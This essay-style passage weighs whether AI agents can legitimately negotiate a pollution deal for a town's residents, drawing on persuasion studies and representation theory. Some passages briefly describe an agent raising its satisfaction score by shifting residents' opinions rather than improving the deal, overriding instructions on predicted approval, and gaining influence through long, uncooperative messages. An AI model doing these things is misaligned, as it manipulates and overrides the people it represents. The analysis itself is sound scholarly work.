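AI persuasion is a newer problem. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of people in four experiments. In the main one, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn £1,000 for the best performance. They raised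 agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 residents supported the factory deal and a persuader talked to all the others. Support would rise to 5,840 at the AI's rate, which is a majority, and to 4,720 at the best human rate, which is short of one. Residents may be harder to persuade than these participants, whose own health and money were not at stake and who gave their answers right after the conversation. But in a separate experiment with real donations to Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

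The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight more hours training against it. A similar limit would help in the factory case, but an agent as persuasive as a champion debater could still talk to every household at once.

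The representative agent should therefore not campaign for the deal it negotiated. It would be defending its own work, and its supplier may want a success to advertise. The corporate agent should not be allowed to canvass residents either. Every resident could receive the same short document, with the cases for and against the deal written by people who hold those views. Nobody could stop residents from asking their own chatbots about the deal, but neither negotiating party would control the answers.

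### A review that can still change something

Ratification takes effect from the date of the original act. Suppose the agent signed without authority, the factory began emitting more smoke in January, and the residents approved the deal in June. The smoke from January to June would then count as permitted, and a resident who became ill in March might lose a claim because of a vote she opposed. Because a reviewer cannot undo the illness, most of the review should take place before the emissions rise.

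A workable procedure might look like this.

1. The agent signs a provisional agreement. The factory keeps its offer open for 60 days, emissions stay where they are, and the $5 million goes into escrow, an account that neither side controls.
2. During the first 30 days, an independent reviewer interviews 400 randomly chosen residents, with extra interviews among people at high medical risk, and anyone can report an error in the mandate.
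3. The reviewer publishes the findings, including any step the agent took without authority. If the errors could have changed the mandate, the organisers correct it before anyone votes.
4. The residents vote by secret ballot. A deal needs 60% of the votes cast and a minimum turnout, which the residents set before the talks.
5. If the deal passes, residents have another 30 days to challenge the approval. The factory may not start building or raise its emissions until the reviewer has decided these challenges.
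6. The trust then pays out $4.5 million, or $450 each, and keeps $500,000 for a year to correct mistakes.
7. After that year the approval is final, unless someone concealed an important fact. The agreement itself still ends after five years.

The reviewer should check whether the errors could have changed the result. If 52% of the residents had found the $4 million limit acceptable, errors affecting 6% of them could have turned that majority into a minority, but not if 65% had. Even when the errors could not have changed the result, the reviewer should check whether they fell mainly on one group, such as the people the night-time cap protects.

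The remedy should depend on the fault and on how much has already happened.

| What the reviewer finds | Before emissions rise | After emissions rise |
|---|---|---|
| Some eligible people were left off the roll | Add them and let them vote | Pay them from the $500,000 |
| The survey left out every tenant | Correct the mandate and negotiate again if necessary | Hold a new vote on whether the agreement continues |
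| The agent signed below the residents' limit | Treat the deal as unauthorised unless the residents adopt it | Make the supplier pay the difference |
| The factory hid evidence about the smoke | Cancel the vote | Stop the extra emissions and compensate the people harmed |

The money held back would be enough to pay $500 each to 1,000 people missing from the roll. If nobody claimed it, every resident would receive another $50. The money held back would not pay for serious illness, so the factory should also carry insurance or post a separate bond.

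Finality matters to the residents as well as to the factory, because uncertainty lowers the price. Suppose the right to emit more is worth $8 million to the factory, but it would waste $10 million on equipment if a reviewer cancelled the deal after construction. If there is a 20% chance of this, and the factory would get its payment back, the most it can afford to pay is the sum P at which

0.8 × (8 − P) = 0.2 × 10,

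which gives $5.5 million. That is $2.5 million less than it could pay for a certain right. If the same review took place before construction, a cancellation would waste very little and the factory could afford almost the full $8 million.

The exception for concealed facts leaves some of this uncertainty, but the factory can largely control it by disclosing what it knows. Without the exception, a company in DuPont's position could withhold its health data for a year and then rely on an approval that no resident could challenge.

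## What would make such an agreement legitimate?

Suppose the residents near the factory approve the $5 million deal with 62% of the vote, and the reviewer finds no serious fault in how the agent obtained it. A resident who voted no may still ask why the deal should bind her. An agreement is legitimate if the people it binds, including those who wanted something else, have good reason to accept it as binding. A court can find the deal legally valid without showing that she has such a reason, and a resident who is satisfied with the deal may have overlooked good reasons to object.

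Political theorists have proposed several tests of whether one party properly represents others. They had human representatives in mind, so some of the tests are hard to apply to software.

### Authorised, accountable and acting for the residents

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the usual starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she separated authorisation (how a representative gets the position) from accountability (how constituents can respond to what the representative does with it). Neither sets a standard for how well a representative behaves, so Pitkin added a test of whether the representative serves the constituents' interests while staying responsive to what they want.

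The factory agent passes the test of authorisation if the residents approved its mandate and the roll was sound. Pitkin's further test is harder to apply. She allowed a representative some independence, so the agent could pursue an unforeseen offer, such as moving the chimney. But she also thought a representative should not be in serious, lasting conflict with the people represented. If most of the town still objected after hearing why the agent preferred a new chimney to more money, the agent would fail her test even if the chimney was the better bargain.

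The residents' interests also differ. The philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. An agent could similarly serve 9,400 residents well and harm the 600 with breathing problems. Averaging the benefit across all residents would hide that harm, so a reviewer should apply the test to each group separately.

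Some theorists also want representatives to share the experiences of the people they speak for. Pitkin thought constituents should choose representatives for what they do, but the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that shared experience helps when a group has reason to distrust outsiders. An AI agent has no experience of living with the smoke. The panel that answers the agent's questions could partly make up for this if the organisers drew some of its 15 members from the worst-affected streets.

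### A claim that residents can reject

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that Pitkin's account takes the represented people and their interests as given. He instead treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and others may reject. In his scheme, a maker puts forward a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent, and offers this claim to an audience.

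In the factory case, the residents' association is the maker and the agent is the subject. The object is a picture of the town, perhaps as 10,000 people who would sell some of their clean air at the right price. The referent is the actual residents, and the audience is the residents and the factory.

An agent's picture of the people it represents can differ a great deal from the people themselves. An interviewer who asks a resident what payment she would accept already portrays her as a seller. If she thinks nobody should be able to buy permission to pollute her street, the interviewer will record that she refuses any sum, which puts her at the top of a price scale even though she objects to setting a price at all. Saward argues that the familiar debate about delegates and trustees misses this problem because both sides assume that constituents have fixed, knowable interests.

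People can dispute the picture, a response he calls "reading back". For example, Michael Howard, the Conservative leader at Britain's 2005 election, portrayed voters as deeply worried about immigration, and the result did not support his portrayal. Residents could dispute the agent's picture by voting against its deal, but by then the talks would be over. They could dispute it more effectively if the association published the agent's description of the town before the talks and invited corrections.

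A claim to represent people can also silence them. If a resident stood up to speak at a planning meeting, the council could tell her that her agent had already spoken for her. Saward warns that elites with privileged access to technology can use such claims as weapons.

It also matters who accepts the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that an audience can make someone an informal representative simply by treating them as one. The factory could do this by opening talks with an agent that a charity had set up for the town. The agent would then have influence, even though no resident had approved it. Montanaro (2008), in *Self-Authorized Representatives*, observes that people and groups increasingly claim to represent others without formal authorisation. The charity's agent could reasonably publish air readings and criticise the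 factory's offers, but it should not be able to sign away the residents' rights.

In *Making Representations*, Saward argues that acceptance by an "appropriate constituency under certain conditions" can give a claim to represent people some democratic legitimacy. He thinks this judgement belongs to the constituents, not outside theorists. But someone still has to specify the conditions. Acceptance shows little if the residents heard only from the factory, or if they needed the cash too badly to refuse. Someone also has to decide which constituency is "appropriate", which brings back the boundary problem.

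### Acting on a judgement that comes later

Voters traditionally judge a representative by whether she kept the promises she made when they chose her. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls this promissory representation and compares it with newer forms. An anticipatory representative does what she expects voters to reward at the next election, whatever she promised at the last one. Mansbridge argues that anticipatory representation does not meet promissory standards of accountability but has standards of its own.

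The factory agent is mainly a promissory representative, because its mandate sets out in advance what it will do. On issues the mandate doesn't cover, the agent could try to anticipate what residents will think later. For example, if people in other towns had come to regret ten-year agreements, it could press for a shorter one before any resident thought of asking.

The agent's choices would depend on when residents are asked to judge the deal. If the supplier trained the agent to score well in a survey one month after payment, it would probably favour cash. Training it on a survey in the fourth year, after residents had lived with the smoke, would make it give more weight to filters. An agent that talked to residents every week could also raise its score by changing their opinions without improving the deal. A prediction that residents will later approve should therefore not allow the agent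 to override a clear instruction, such as the refusal to sell the night-time cap.

In surrogate representation, another of Mansbridge's forms, a legislator speaks for people in other districts, who cannot vote for her. The agent could likewise pass on complaints from people in the next valley, but it would have no authority to name a price for them.

### Who answers for the agent

Politicians can lose their seats if they wrongly predict how voters will judge them. It is not obvious that an AI agent can be accountable at all, because it does not face that penalty.

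In later work, Mansbridge separates two meanings of accountability. In one, representatives explain what they did and why, ideally in a conversation where both sides ask questions. Software could do part of this unusually well, because it could answer each of the 10,000 residents in their own language at any hour, which no human negotiator could. But residents would still need to check its explanations against the log.

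The other meaning is punishment for bad conduct. Residents can revoke the mandate and switch the agent off, which prevents further mistakes. But a program has no salary or reputation to protect, so the threat of removal would not deter it as it would a politician. Any deterrent has to apply to the people and organisations that build, choose and run the agent.

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) studied a similar problem with international organisations, which the people they affect cannot vote out. They identified seven mechanisms, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of which could put pressure on somebody responsible for the factory agent.

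| Mechanism | How it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The residents' association dismisses the manager who oversees the agent | It cannot dismiss the supplier's staff |
| Supervisory | A public regulator inspects the supplier | No regulator may have that power |
| Fiscal | The agent's funder withholds money | This works only until the funder has paid in full |
| Legal | A court makes the supplier pay compensation | Residents have to prove what went wrong |
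| Market | Other towns choose a different supplier | Towns may be a tiny part of the supplier's business |
| Peer | Associations in other towns review the negotiation | They can criticise but not compel |
| Reputational | The auditor publishes its findings | Few people may read them |

These mechanisms could all fail if everyone involved can blame someone else. After a bad deal, the supplier might blame the mandate, the association might blame the model, and the organisers might blame the residents for not correcting their interviews. Before the talks, the association should name one person for each stage who will answer for it in public. If the chair who chose the agent had to stand for re-election within a year, residents could at least vote her out.

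Mansbridge would rely less on punishment and more on selecting a representative who already has her own reasons to do what constituents want. For example, a neighbour whose daughter has asthma would need little supervision when negotiating over clean air. An AI agent can behave well in trials, but it has no such personal stake, and residents can judge it only by its past conduct. They should therefore supervise it more closely than they would the neighbour.

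### What people should keep for themselves

Some writers on AI and democracy would give agents a large role but reserve certain tasks for people. They argue that democracy needs delegation as well as participation. Citizens already delegate to legislators, government agencies and lawyers, so there is no decisive reason to rule out delegating to software.

These writers want agents that serve only citizens. Such an agent could help its user act on her considered goals, protect her from surveillance and manipulation, and argue for her against powerful opponents. For example, it could advise someone a rich opponent is trying to silence with lawsuits. Advocacy would probably do the most good for groups, because collective action takes more time than most people have. A civil society organisation could use agents to consult millions of members, form coalitions with the members' own agents and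 challenge a company's version of events.

The factory agent fits this description as long as the residents control it. Like Kapoor and colleagues, these writers fear agents that the large technology companies control. A competitive market in which people could easily switch agents would reduce the danger, but the writers doubt it would last without deliberate support.

One proposal for limiting delegation draws on the political theorist Mark Warren, who says democratic institutions have to include people, form a shared agenda and will, and make collective decisions. Under this proposal, agents may assist with all three tasks but should not take them over.

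Part of the value of inclusion comes from people taking part in person and from others making room for them. If an agent speaks for a tenant whom the town has always ignored, the town may learn her opinion but still hasn't included her.

Forming a shared will can also change what people want. The tenant who would take $100 for the smoke might ask for more after listening to the parent of an asthmatic child, and the parent might soften after hearing about the tenant's debts. If their agents exchange messages overnight instead, the tenant and the parent don't hear each other. Residents should also set the agenda, since an agent built to negotiate a price is unlikely to ask whether clean air should be for sale.

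The argument is strongest for the final decision. Democracies have to settle deep conflicts, so their procedures must be simple enough for the losing side to see how a decision came about, challenge it and accept it. Neural networks are too complex for this, even when the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. On this view, democracy is mainly a fair way of settling competing claims, not a search for the position with the most support.

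In the factory case, these limits would leave the agent only the bargaining. Residents would decide at open meetings whether to sell and what to exclude, and would vote on the result. A majority vote would be much easier to explain to someone who lost than a limit that emerged from thousands of agents ranking one another's proposals. The mandate lets the agent accept $6 million without asking, which would be acceptable only if residents then voted on the deal.

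*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* takes a stricter position, that AI should help citizens express and understand views but not speak for them. It cites experimental evidence that delegation worked less well than either majority voting by everyone or letting people abstain. Participants found it hard to judge potential delegates, and delegation concentrated influence. Residents choosing between AI agents might have the same difficulty, and if most of them chose the same model, one company's design decisions could affect most of the town's opinions.

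### When the alternative is no voice

The case for agents is that most affected people never get the kind of participation these writers want to protect. If each of the 10,000 residents spoke for one minute, the meeting would last almost seven days without a break. In practice, a few dozen people with free evenings would speak for the town, and nobody would have authorised them either. *Habermolt* presents this as the basic trade-off of representation, which solves the problem of scale but creates a "legitimacy gap" because people have others decide for them.

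Salkin gives several reasons for letting an outsider speak for a group. Its members may have no access to the meeting, find the work too burdensome, or face an audience that would not believe them. Identifying themselves may put them in danger, or they may have asked the outsider to speak for them. For example, a worker who fears dismissal has good reason to let someone else describe the factory's smoke. Salkin was writing about human representatives, but the worker's reason applies equally to using a software agent that keeps her name secret.

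The strength of this argument depends on what happens without a deal. In the invented case, the law forbids the extra smoke unless the residents agree. Without an agent, they would probably receive no payment but would keep their cleaner air, so a bad agent could leave them worse off than none. In a town where residents had no right to refuse, the company might only have to invite written comments before expanding. Even a mediocre agent could then add to the few letters the company would otherwise receive, and the agent would have no power to give anything away.

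The lack of other options is therefore a better reason to let an agent speak for residents than to let it sign an agreement for them. Even an agent that only speaks carries some risk, because a council might use it as an excuse to cancel public meetings, and residents would then lose their few minutes at the microphone.

### How people rated agents that spoke for them

Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested "pluralistic agents", each of which deliberates for one person. In a preregistered study, 746 people in the United States each took part in three processes, each dividing a budget among four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy.

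| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant debated with four AI agents that played invented people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the participant, then debated for her | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed her, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants rated the single AI as less fair than either direct discussion or pluralistic agents, which they rated about equally fair. The difference between those two was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a negligible advantage for agents to an advantage of 0.12 standard deviations for direct discussion, so people may still find it slightly fairer to speak for themselves.

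People also changed their minds slightly more when they took part themselves. Participants moved an average of 15.4 percentage points of their own budget after a direct discussion, compared with 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. This small difference fits the argument that people form a shared will partly by taking part in person.

No participant debated with another human. Opinion was evenly split when Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare having an agent with talking to other humans. The budgets were imaginary, so nobody faced a real loss. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and this would matter far more to a resident who had to breathe the smoke afterwards.

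A separate experiment used 5,947 deliberations between agents that represented simulated people. Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the group's final budget came to each person's own. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated preferences in numbers or spoke later. Among the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

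In a follow-up using only Google's Gemini models, every ten extra words per message brought the group's budget 0.36 percentage points closer to that of the person the agent represented. If that effect is constant, an agent that writes 100 words per message gains about 3.4 points over one that writes 5. Having an agent in the discussion at all brought the budget only 6.2 points closer, compared with groups the person did not belong to.

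This undermines the equal standing that gives outvoted residents a reason to accept the result. A resident who knew about the effect could tell her agent to be stubborn and long-winded, and her neighbours might never learn why their agents had achieved less. In the study with real people, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same number of turns, to use when it likes, but have not tested this. For the factory mandate, organisers could avoid debates between agents by having the agents only interview residents, then using a published rule to combine the answers.

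*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum in November 2025 where 503 people in the United States and India were asked what agents should be allowed to do. They received balanced briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies took part in the project. Forum participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial uses. They were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalised an action.

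The factory deal involves both health and money, so this supports holding a vote before the agent can bind anyone. But the forum was about agents that serve individual users. A user can block her own agent's purchase by refusing to approve it, while a resident who votes no may still be bound by the deal.

### Feeling fairly treated

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested a way to increase it in an experiment with 181 online workers. An AI interviewer with a synthetic voice spent about 45 minutes asking people about their lives and views on workplace policies, such as the minimum wage.

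An interactive display then placed each interviewee on a scale of predicted support for a proposal. Users listened to recordings of three people with different views, considered how each might vote, and then saw the majority's decision. All participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display rated the process as more legitimate. They also said they trusted other participants more and understood them better. The display did not consistently make them more willing to talk to people they disagreed with, partly because it sometimes drew attention to divisions.

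The factory's neighbours could benefit from hearing one another in this way before they vote. But the display told people about each other without giving them more power over the decision. A company could pay for a similar display to make residents feel better about a poor deal. Participants in Project Deal rated their deals as fair even when a weaker model got them worse prices.

Ratings can also be misleadingly low, because a resident who loses an honest vote may call it unfair out of disappointment. Organisers should still ask people how the process felt, since a low score from one group may reveal an unnoticed fault. But a high score cannot make up for a voter roll that leaves out the tenants.

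### What the majority owes to people who voted no

If everyone voted and 62% approved the deal, 3,800 residents opposed it. Some wanted a higher price, some thought the town should not sell clean air at all, and some expected the smoke to make them ill. Paying each of them $500 treats these objections as the same.

A majority vote is a reasonable way to choose a price when everyone has roughly the same amount at stake, but it is a much weaker justification for imposing a serious health risk on a few people. Residents with breathing problems therefore need protection that does not depend on winning the vote, such as the night-time cap and compensation for actual illness.

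The agreement expires after five years, so people who lose one vote have a chance to win the next. That chance means little to the 600 if the same majority outvotes them every time. The night-time cap should therefore stay in force at each renewal unless the people it protects agree to change it.

People who lose should also have had a proper chance to argue their case. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati thinks a representative's main job is to disagree with others on the constituents' behalf rather than merge their interests. An agent that speaks for the whole town has to settle the town's disagreements before it can start negotiating. The residents with breathing problems could have a second agent with the right to question the first and send its objections to every voter. The factory might exploit a visible split by tailoring its offer to the majority, so the second agent should raise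 its objections privately with the panel until there is a provisional deal.

Dissenters who lose the vote should remain free to criticise the agreement, report breaches and campaign for stricter laws. A resident who refuses her $500 payment on principle should keep the same protections as everyone else.

### Can a private deal replace public law?

Even a town that agrees unanimously should not be able to settle everything by contract, because environmental law also protects people who are not on the roll, such as commuters who breathe the smoke and families who may move in later.

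| What the factory proposes | Should the residents be able to agree? |
|---|---|
| Cleaner filters than the law requires | Yes, because the deal adds to the legal protection |
| Extra emissions that the law allows only with their consent | Yes, within the limits that the legislature set |
| Emissions above a limit that protects everyone | No, because the limit is not theirs to waive |
| A promise not to report breaches to inspectors | No, because other people depend on those reports |

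The hypothetical deal is of the second kind, so it gets part of its legitimacy from the legislature that gave the residents the choice. That legitimacy would be weaker if the legislature had let one town approve smoke that mostly drifts into another.

A private deal can also weaken public law without breaking it. Once each resident has $500, the town has less reason to campaign for a national limit that would protect other towns. If the terms are secret, regulators and other communities also learn less about how the smoke harms people. The writers who want agents to act as citizens' advocates warn that a country can hold free elections and still have little self-government if private companies control much of what matters. This could happen if factories got consent one town at a time through agents from a few AI companies, even if residents approved every deal in a local vote.

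Krier would reply that regulation is slow and blunt. He has a point, since a private deal might bring new filters years before a law did. But that is a reason to let companies promise more than the law demands, not to let an old contract delay a better law. The agreement should therefore specify that any stricter rule applies to the factory immediately, without compensation from the residents or the public.

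The factory would pay less for permission that a new law could cancel. It could reduce its risk by paying $1 million a year for five years. If a new law ended the extra emissions after three years, the factory would owe nothing more, and each resident would have received $300 but would lose the remaining $200. The town would therefore have a reason to oppose the law. A single payment that residents keep whatever happens would remove that reason, although the factory would then offer less than $5 million. Either way, the environmental regulator should see the full terms before the vote and be able to block any part that weakens protection for people outside the town.
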